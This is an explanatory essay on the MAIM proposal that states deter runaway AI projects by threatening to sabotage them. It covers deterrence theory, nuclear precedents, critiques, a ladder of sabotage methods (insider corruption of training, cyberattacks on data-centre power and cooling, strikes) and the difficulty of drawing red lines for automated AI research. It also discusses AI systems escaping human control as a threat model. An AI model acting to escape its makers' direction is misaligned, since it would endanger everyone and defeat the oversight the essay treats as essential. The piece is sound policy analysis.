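# Threats of Foreign Sabotage as Deterrence Against a Runaway AI Project

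## What does it mean to deter an AI project by threatening sabotage?

In international security, deterring an AI project by threatening sabotage means warning a rival that the project will be damaged if the work goes past a certain point. The state making the threat fears what the rival might do with a very powerful AI system, or what the system might do on its own. If the rival believes the threat, it holds back and no sabotage is needed. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that any state bidding for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation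 could deter such bids.

The idea takes most of its vocabulary from the study of nuclear weapons. It also depends on the claim that a single AI project could threaten the survival of other countries, which many people would find odd.

### How deterrence works

*Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021) defines deterrence as discouraging someone, usually a state, from taking an unwanted action. Strategists use the term "compellence" for forcing someone to do something. Warning a rival not to start an AI project is deterrence, while demanding that it switch off a running project is closer to compellence and requires a bigger concession, because the rival government has already spent the money.

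MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses Taiwan as a military example. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Berkeley nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.) The United States wants to keep China from invading the island. The red line, the act that would trigger a response, is the start of a large-scale attack. The threat is American military intervention and severe economic penalties. For the threat to work, Beijing has to believe that Washington is able and willing to carry it out, even though a war would also do Americans great harm. China's leaders must also expect the response to hurt China more than taking Taiwan would benefit them. MIRI adds some less obvious conditions. The deterring state must be able to see when the other state crosses the line, and the other state must have no way to get what it wants without crossing it. An invasion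 of Taiwan easily meets both conditions, because China could not hide an invasion fleet or take the island without one.

Under its policy of "strategic ambiguity", Washington deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight. This vagueness carries risks. Mazarr points to Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990, where the United States had made no clear threat and the attackers persuaded themselves that a quick seizure would go unanswered. But a state that makes a clear threat must prepare to act on it, and may raise tensions with a rival that had no intention of attacking.

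Deterrence ultimately depends on what the threatened state believes. Drawing on decades of case studies and statistical work, Mazarr considers a potential aggressor's perceptions and motives more important than the local balance of forces. Japan attacked a stronger United States in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was national ruin, and a government that believes this is very hard to deter. A threat also has to be conditional, because a state that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. This is why successful deterrence has usually come with some reassurance that the state will be safe if it shows restraint.

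Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a parked car with cameras, anti-theft devices and an empty back seat so that a thief goes elsewhere. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens a penalty for it, such as sanctions or nuclear retaliation. Mazarr reports that most classic studies find denial more reliable. Soldiers in an invader's path show that the defender cares about the territory, whereas an aggressor can hope that the defender will find a threatened punishment too dangerous to carry out.

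A threat to sabotage an AI project is mainly a threat of denial, because the rival loses what it was trying to build. If the threat extends to targets unrelated to AI, it becomes a threat of punishment. In Mazarr's account, the capability to deny is roughly the capability to defend, as with tanks that stay on the defender's side of the border and act only if the enemy invades. But a state that denies a rival its AI project has to attack something inside the rival's territory or networks. Denial by sabotage may therefore lack the stability that strategists associate with denial.

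Such an attack would also be preventive, meaning that it targets a rival that may become too strong to resist later but is not about to strike. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, targets an enemy that is about to strike, as when a government sees bombers fuelling on the runway. A state that sabotages an unfinished AI system is acting on a forecast that may be wrong.

### Why one AI project might alarm other governments

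The forecast concerns superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. They worry most that it would arise through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and design their successors without human researchers. In their example, one AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would fit ten years of development into one. A rival a few months behind at the start of that year could be the equivalent of years behind by the end.

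Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that 1,224 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a letter in 2026 stating that the top companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

If a recursion succeeds and its owners keep control of it, the fear is that they would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that they could impose their will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a lesser dominance, in which one state could coerce others, for example with an AI-built cyberweapon, but their nuclear arsenals would still protect them from the worst. To overcome those arsenals, a state would have to find its enemies' submarines, track their mobile missile launchers, or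 shoot down the missiles they fired. Superintelligence matters on this view because it could speed up work on all three at once.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage can exist, and cites work by Coates, by Mitre and colleagues, and by Winter-Levy and Lalwani on the obstacles. The main obstacle is retaliation. The leading state would need to reduce the expected harm from a counterstrike to a level its leaders found acceptable, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Even one undetected missile submarine could destroy several cities.

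These doubts may not reassure foreign governments. Patell and Guest point out that governments will act on what they fear, and could consider preventive war over an advantage that turns out to be impossible. The project they fear could also belong to a company. When DeepMind built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. Scholars differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

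The other fear is loss of control, in which the AI system escapes meaningful human direction and its makers cannot stop it. Such a system would endanger everyone, whichever country built it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that loss of control is the likely result if anyone starts a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards. This is a judgement, and they acknowledge that nobody could run repeated large-scale tests of a recursion's later stages without risking the disaster itself. They note that before the first atomic test, the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race, by contrast, might accept a chance of catastrophe above ten per cent if losing to a rival looked worse.

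A worried rival has reason to threaten sabotage whether or not it thinks the project's owners will keep control, because it expects to suffer in either case. A government running such a project would already have reason to stop if it took loss of control seriously, so the threat would mainly influence governments that discount that danger or think the potential gain is worth the risk.

### What there is to sabotage

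A leading AI system has a large physical footprint. Training one takes many thousands of specialised chips, which supply the computing power, or compute. Only a small number of factories can make these chips, and the data centres that house them need electricity and constant cooling. Training produces the model weights, the long list of numbers that makes up the finished system, which a saboteur might steal or corrupt. A foreign service could also try to recruit or blackmail the researchers and engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues treat all of these as possible targets, with methods ranging from spying and covert interference to missile strikes.

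These targets differ in how long they take to restore or replace. An operator with good backups can restore corrupted weights. A destroyed data centre takes much longer to replace, and a chip factory longer still, though attacking a factory doesn't affect chips already in use.

Private companies own most of what a saboteur would target. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that some of the world's most powerful corporations are funding the projects that aim at superintelligence, and Patell and Guest note that in the United States, companies seem to have a stronger motive and ability to build powerful AI than the government does. A foreign state that threatened an American AI project would therefore be trying to influence the US government by threatening a company's property. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, the threatened government owns the arsenal.

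### Nuclear precedents

The name MAIM is a play on MAD, or mutual assured destruction, the condition that held between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Each had enough well-protected nuclear weapons to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither could gain by striking first. This was purely deterrence by punishment, since retaliation would have saved nobody. It also made defences dangerous, because a side that could shoot down incoming missiles might be tempted to attack, and its rival might be tempted to attack sooner for fear of losing its power to retaliate. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two countries agreed to limit such defences and so remain vulnerable to each other.

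MAD deterred the use of weapons that both sides already had. Threats against an AI project aim to stop a rival from building something, so a closer precedent is the preventive-war thinking of the early nuclear age. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell opposed war for most of his life, yet Hendrycks and colleagues recall that he proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise. The reasoning was that one side could attack at tolerable risk only while it alone had the bomb. The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but again held off. Hendrycks and colleagues cite both episodes as evidence that fear of a rising rival can lead leaders to consider such attacks, but the episodes also show that leaders may decide against them.

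### Force behind a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, brought the idea of airstrikes on data centres into public debate. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that this asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every advanced chip sold and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

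Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied this in notes he added within days, writing that the attack would use conventional weapons and that the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons should stand. He accepted a different criticism, that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that Israel acted alone and that no treaty authorised the raid, which weakens the precedent somewhat.

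In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky compares this force to the force behind a tax law. Most people pay, hardly anyone goes to prison, and everyone can learn in advance what would put them there. The force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He imagines North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs, building an unmonitored data centre from stolen chips. The great powers would first explain that they are frightened and that the data centre must close, and would destroy it only if diplomacy failed. He argues for naming airstrikes bluntly because wars have started when a government misread soft diplomatic language. One of his examples is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which Mazarr also uses.

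MAIM needs no treaty, so its threats serve a different purpose from those in Yudkowsky's scheme. Under his scheme, the states making the threat have given up the same activity themselves and are enforcing a common rule, with the world's chips gathered in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Between rivals without a treaty, each state decides alone what counts as dangerous, relies largely on its spies to find out whether the other is doing it, and may be running a project of its own that is nearly as advanced. The target then has good reason to suspect that talk of safety covers an attempt to get ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a treaty without verification is ineffective and that states will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. They think mutual threats can restrain rivals first and give them a reason to accept inspections later.

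In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare an internationally agreed halt with a world of mutual sabotage threats. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as both low under a halt. Under sabotage threats, they rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control as middling. In favour of the threats, they note that AI development would slow down and states would need to cooperate very little, whereas a halt would be difficult to bring about. The ratings are their own judgements, and both work at MIRI, which favours the halt. They also assume that the halt holds. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the remaining members would face much the same choice as a rival under MAIM. The treaty would give them a better legal case for acting, but it would not make the project an easier target.

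## What does the 2025 proposal claim?

MAIM is the deterrence part of a three-part plan. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI models away from terrorists, and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls those two parts highly conventional, since the United States already controls chip exports and wants more chip factories at home. MAIM is the unusual part. It contains a prediction about how states will behave and a recommendation about how they should, and both depend on the same few premises.

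### The premises

The argument begins with the dilemma described earlier, that rivals are in danger whether or not the project's owners keep control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* also describes this dilemma.

If the owners do keep control, the danger to a rival comes from being far behind. China would have much less to fear from American superintelligence if its own systems were always nearly as good. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, use this point against the premise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They estimated that China was about six months behind and thought the gap might stay small, because progress could be gradual and China could probably steal American model weights. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replied to several critics in *AI Deterrence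 Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion.

Anyone who accepts this premise also has a reason not to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), published three months before MAIM appeared, argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. It reasons that if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and states put their survival first, a race raises the risks of both great-power war and loss of control.

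The next premise is that rivals will act before the project succeeds, because afterwards it would be too late. A promise of good behaviour would not help much, since nothing could force the winner to keep it. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was for peaceful use. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a stronger assurance, in which the United States builds its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same restriction. Delaney suspects that Washington would be reluctant to limit itself that much. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it. That makes preparation likely, but ordering an attack is a much bigger step.

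The proposal also assumes that an AI project is easier to sabotage than to protect. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and too hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax" and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

If all these premises hold, a state that tries to gain dominance can expect a rival to disable its project, and a government that understands this has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could reach this position without a treaty, just by recognising their situation.

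Despite the word "mutual", one willing rival is enough to stop a project, and that rival doesn't need a project of its own. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece the same three authors published in Time to accompany the paper, names Vladimir Putin as a leader who has little chance of getting the technology first and might therefore threaten sabotage. A country in that position has no comparable AI project to lose in return, so something else would have to restrain it, such as American conventional or nuclear forces.

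### A "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as an alternative to three other strategies. They reject leaving AI unrestricted because it would help terrorists, and they reject a voluntary moratorium because states could not verify it. They also reject a plan for the United States to concentrate its effort in one government-led programme, reach superintelligence first and use it to gain a strategic monopoly. That plan had support in Washington, where a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI in late 2024.

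Such a programme would be hard to hide. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that satellites would reveal a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

In the decision tree in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States gets its monopoly only if China does not sabotage the American programme, the programme outpaces China's, the Americans keep control of the recursion, and the recursion delivers superintelligence or a superweapon. If China does sabotage the programme, the two countries are already in a serious confrontation. Losing control of the recursion could lead to what the paper calls omnicide, the death of everyone.

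In the paper's worked example, the programme escapes sabotage, outpaces China and stays under control, but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that such a programme typically leads to extreme escalation.

This conclusion depends heavily on China taking superintelligence seriously enough to risk war before anyone has built it. Mowshowitz thinks that is far from obvious and finds the tree too pessimistic. Countries have rarely struck a rival's weapons programme to stop it, even when a strike would have made strategic sense and the threat was less speculative. A successful strike also does not automatically lead to escalation. Mowshowitz still considers a headlong race unwise, because it could push China into a race it had not been pursuing very hard.

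### The escalation ladder

The paper ranks the possible responses to a dangerous project from least to most hostile. The least hostile is espionage, which a state needs to learn what a rival is building before it can decide whether to interfere. Next is covert sabotage. Recruited or blackmailed insiders might corrupt the system or its training data, or hackers might degrade the training so that the finished AI performs poorly. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

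The next step up from covert sabotage is an open cyberattack, for instance on a data centre's cooling or on a nearby power plant. If that failed, some leaders might consider kinetic strikes on the data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. As the most extreme step, a state could turn to wider hostilities or threaten assets unrelated to AI.

The lower rungs are supposed to both slow the project and warn the government behind it. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the warning when they consider a government determined to build superintelligence whatever the consequences. They argue that small attacks would show that government which methods its rivals fear most, and it might switch to less risky ones. But covert sabotage is a poor way to warn anyone. If the engineers blame a software bug for their disappointing results, the attack delays the project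 without serving as a warning. If the victim does notice the attack, it can repair the damage and may want to retaliate.

### Why the authors expect hardening to fail

A government that feared sabotage could try to protect its project by building data centres underground, since those above ground have no reliable defence against modern missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times longer than ordinary construction, adding several years. It would also cost far more, leaving less money for chips, and cooling a huge supercomputer below ground would be difficult.

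Even a finished bunker would leave the project exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. A rival could also sabotage the site during its long construction, or threaten other things the owner values, such as non-AI infrastructure, before the bunker went into use. The latter would be a threat of punishment, which the owner may find harder to believe.

The argument therefore concerns how long hardening takes as much as how well it protects. Hardening would be a poor choice for a country racing a close competitor, because the competitor could use the extra years to catch up. A country that began early, or could spread its computing over many sites, might be set back less. The evidence on how much protection these measures would give is more mixed than the paper suggests.

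### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect MAIM to stay stable on its own. They mainly recommend that each side know the other's escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war. They also want states to develop better cyberattacks, which would give leaders an alternative to missiles, and to keep large numbers of chips away from reckless governments and extremist groups, since deterrence works only on people who care about the consequences.

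Some of the other measures would make AI projects easier to attack. The paper recommends putting large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to keep attacks away from cities. Hendrycks noted in the interview by Frazier and colleagues that an attacker could stop a data centre by disabling the power plant beside it, which would do much more harm if the plant also supplied a city. The paper also proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It warns that even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival into acting.

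Inspections would help a worried state tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Most large data centres run consumer and business services, and a government that relied only on spies might attack the wrong target. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, and that AI could do some of the inspecting. The more cooperative versions of MAIM include joint off-switches, which would let a worried state halt a project without attacking it.

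Hendrycks's preference for openness is also why he does not want AI companies to secure themselves fully against foreign intelligence services. In the interview, he said this would take many years and damage American competitiveness. It would probably mean dismissing Chinese researchers and requiring security clearances, and rivals would be more nervous if they could see less. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed surveillance flights over their territory. Yet the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for strong protection of model weights against terrorists. The two aims are compatible only if companies can keep terrorists out while remaining visible to the Chinese state. That would be difficult, because a state can pass on what it has stolen or lose control of it.

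*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence. In its conclusion, rivals who have stopped racing grow richer from ordinary AI, have more to lose from conflict and gradually relax. They could then begin a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, accepting very little risk and agreeing beforehand how to share the benefits. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants an indefinite ban. The paper's plan also requires much more cooperation than the standoff, since the rivals would have to run the most dangerous stage of AI development together.

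### Prediction or recommendation?

*Superintelligence Strategy* states that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing AI powers, and recommends steps to maintain it. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction of how states would behave or a recommendation for how they should. In the comments beneath their article, a defender of the paper agreed that it could have been clearer. The description and the recommendation are compatible. Mutual vulnerability was a fact of the Cold War, and the two sides still signed a treaty to preserve it. But the two claims need separate evidence, and someone could believe either one without the other.

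The descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default, but the authors have not stated this consistently. The abstract says MAIM already describes the situation, while the executive summary says states are "already approaching" such a dynamic. In Time, the same authors expect that it "will become" the default as nations wake up to the possibility. Two weeks after the paper came out, Hendrycks told an interviewer that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea was on China's radar.

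These statements are consistent if the descriptive claim is treated as two claims. One is that rivals can damage each other's AI projects, which was widely accepted in 2025. The other is that fear of such damage already restrains governments, and Hendrycks's own remarks count against that. According to Mowshowitz, the second claim requires every major player to believe that at least one other takes superintelligence seriously and would try to stop a bid for it, and that the attempt would either work or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would do enough to stop it, and a bomb is much easier to recognise than superintelligence.

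Delaney puts the probability of the descriptive claim at about 25 per cent, taking the United States as the leader and China as its worried rival. This is the product of three estimates. Delaney gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment. If it does, the estimated chance that China will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months is 60 per cent. If that happens, the estimated chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war is also 60 per cent.

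The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the chain fits some versions of MAIM better than others. The middle step requires actual attacks, whereas a deterrent that worked perfectly would never be used. Delaney allows for this, noting that Washington's best course might be not to race visibly if it expected China to attack and expected to back down itself.

The normative claim is that governments should preserve MAIM because it is the safest realistic way to reach superintelligence. To assess it, Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown in which the United States and China share the future, and an American race that China does nothing to stop. The slowdown looks best to someone who thinks making AI safe will take much longer than a race would allow. Someone who fears nuclear war more, or who strongly prefers a future led by the United States,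 may disagree.

Governments could also deliberately undermine MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of hardening AI projects, concealing their progress and threatening massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff in which nobody has agreed on the rules. The commenter who defended the paper accepted that the strategy was plausible, though destabilising. If so, MAIM is the default only until a leading state spends heavily to escape it.

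### Seven conditions for nuclear deterrence

Much of the criticism concerns the comparison with MAD. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and ask whether each holds for AI.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Missing: progress is gradual, and a leader can advance in steps too small to justify an attack |
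| Visibility | Governments can see missiles coming in time to react | Missing: a state might hide a project, and outsiders might misjudge its capabilities |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Missing: an AI-run attack could imitate another country's methods |
| A surviving ability to retaliate | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Uncertain: nobody knows what an advanced AI attack could disable |
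| A response that works | The enemy cannot intercept the retaliation | Uncertain: sabotage may fail, and the victim may rebuild or move the project |
| Control over the weapon | Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | Uncertain: an AI system might escape its owner |
| Mutual understanding | Each side knows that the other conditions hold | Missing: governments do not yet operate on MAIM's principles |

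### Does the reply answer the objections?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test. MAD depends on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state disables a rival's project because it sees the project as an imminent threat. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM needs neither a second strike nor attribution, since a government can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Khoja has suggested that the essay may make a better case for AI deterrence than the original paper.

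The authors had encouraged the reading they now reject. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns in its conclusion that a state seeking a monopoly can expect "a retaliatory response", and the Time article says that destabilising projects "will provoke retaliation". Hendrycks did tell his interviewer in March that he had chosen the acronym largely to allude to MAD and that the two differed in many ways. Hendrycks and Khoja are also generous in calling such sabotage "preemption", since the original paper more accurately calls it preventive.

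Still, the reply answers some of the objections. Wildeford and Delaney's point about attribution concerns attacks by AI systems, whereas MAIM is about attacks on AI projects. Anonymity may even make the threat more believable, because a saboteur who expects to escape blame has less to fear. But the victim can't tell from anonymous sabotage whose demands it has to meet. The paper itself assumes that an AI could escape control, which gives rivals another reason to intervene, so that possibility isn't an objection to MAIM either.

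The objection about a surviving ability to retaliate also fails, at least in its original form. A country that loses a data centre to sabotage still has its spies, hackers and missiles, and can use them against the saboteur's own AI project. But secure nuclear forces also allowed Cold War leaders to wait when a warning was ambiguous, because they knew enough weapons would survive to answer a real attack. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may no longer be able to stop a rival that has superintelligence. Replacing retaliation with pre-emption removes the need for a second strike, but it also gives governments a reason to act early on weak evidence.

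Whether governments understand the situation depends partly on time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. The idea of attacking a rival's AI project has since gained some ground in the United States. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Jacob Stokes, a former national security adviser, had called for the country to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres. But one analyst's advice is not government policy, and it isn't evidence of what Beijing believes. The objection that governments don't understand the situation therefore still stands, though it is weaker than in 2025.

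Doubts about whether sabotage would work are more serious after the reply, because MAIM relies mainly on denial and an attack therefore has to stop the rival's AI system or delay it long enough to matter. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a rival who pressed on would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions and could justify stronger measures. Knowing those intentions would be useful, but the project would still be running.

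Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as an activity worth deterring and argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. This only partly answers the objection about red lines, since rivals would still need some shared sense of what would provoke an attack. They would also need to see it happening, which is harder with pre-emption because a would-be saboteur has to judge an unfinished project from outside, whereas a missile launch is brief and obvious. The commenter who defended the paper conceded that limited visibility and uncertainty about whether attacks would succeed make MAIM less stable than MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to supply the missing information. But rivals would have to consent to inspections, and the basic version of MAIM is supposed to work without their consent.

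## What would trigger an attack, and could a rival see it?

MAIM is mainly meant to deter an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from today's AI-assisted research because it would be fully autonomous. In a post on X, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected this to take months and thought a rival could detect and disrupt it.

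David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on deterrence, thinks MAIM's main problem is that it lacks a clear, visible red line that nobody can sidestep.

### Small steps towards automated research

AI companies are handing research over to AI gradually, whereas an invasion starts on a particular day. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify a war. If each new model speeds up researchers only a little more than the last, a foreign government may never have an obvious reason to attack.

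The word "fully" gives the line an end point, since a laboratory whose staff still choose the experiments and check the results has not reached it. But a company could gain much of the speedup from automation before then. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, found that a risk report issued by the AI company Anthropic in February 2026 overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it (METR, 2026). This objection is strong because a country could stop just short of MAIM's line and still pull far ahead.

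Abecassis also points out that companies can get closer to automated research without aiming at it. AI research involves a lot of programming, so a company that builds a better programming model for its customers will probably also get a better AI researcher. A red line that covered every such model would cover most of the leading edge of AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to keep benefiting from ordinary AI development. The commenter who defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article described the red line as an application of AI. On that reading, a country may own a model that can do research, provided it does not set thousands of copies to work on a successor without human researchers. This would allow ordinary development to continue, but the line would be much harder to police, because a company could switch from the permitted use to the forbidden one with the same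 model and the same chips.

A model's capabilities can also grow after its main training, as developers train it further and build software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Abecassis notes that even developers cannot fully foresee the results, so a model that looked harmless when inspectors tested it might not stay harmless.

A recent proposal for measuring progress has the same difficulty. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and released Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn the skills that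 matter most for automated research, writing code and solving scientific problems. This is a serious objection to any red line that depends on testing a model, but it has less force against one that depends on how a company uses the model.

### How much time would a rival have?

Arms-control specialists use "breakout" distance to mean how far a country's permitted activity is from a weapon. Abecassis thinks this distance is extremely short for AI. Rivals that react only once a company has deployed systems capable of a recursion are reacting at the last possible moment, and Abecassis cites the view that a recursion might be over before they could identify it.

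Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. They don't say which projections. Elsewhere in the essay, they argue that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" starting research at machine speed. These claims are consistent only if a recursion is fast enough to leave competitors behind but slow enough for their spies and hackers to detect and disrupt it.

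If a recursion lasted months, a rival would also have less warning than that. Suppose it took six months, and the rival's intelligence service needed four of them to become confident that it was happening. The rival government would then have two months to warn the country running the project, try the milder steps on the escalation ladder and see whether they worked. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a response within months is possible, but they assume that the rival notices early.

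### Can a vague threat work?

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that deterrence needs no precise line. They cite American generals, who have indicated that the United States would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that many laws use loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain behaviour.

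The grid may be intact for reasons other than the American threat, but the larger problem with the comparison is that a blackout is impossible to miss. The threat leaves the size of the forbidden attack vague, but the victim would at least know that something had happened. A government watching for a recursion might be unsure both where the line was and whether anyone had reached it. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, because courts decide what "reasonable" means and people can read their past decisions, while rival governments have no court to interpret a threat of sabotage.

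Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless, but they expect regular dialogue to make a vague line clearer. American and Chinese officials could discuss whether research still counts as human-led if one person approves each day's experiments. Such talks would reduce the risk of an attack over a misunderstanding, but neither side could tell from them whether the other was describing its laboratories honestly. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, the first acts of sabotage will show that someone has crossed a line, but deterrence will already have failed once by then.

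### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, an unusually detailed public account of how far automated research had gone. It covers how much of the company's AI research its own AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. According to a Reuters story that KSL published as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. AI collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

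Hendrycks's example of a red line was thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Anthropic already had thousands of AIs, so by August its work differed from his example only in how much people were still involved. An outsider would find human involvement the hardest part to check.

The disclosure reached China within a day. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 published *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) early on 18 September. The article reported that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. It also described how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI does most of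 a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

In February, a foreign government had little to object to. By August the share was far higher, and a government might reasonably have demanded an explanation, but a rival that took MAIM's line literally still had no grounds for an attack. A stricter line, such as half of all research, would have been arbitrary, and would have depended on how the company defined its tasks and on ratings by the company's own model. If a foreign power threatened to attack at a certain percentage, the company would have a strong reason to rate its tasks more cautiously or stop publishing the figure.

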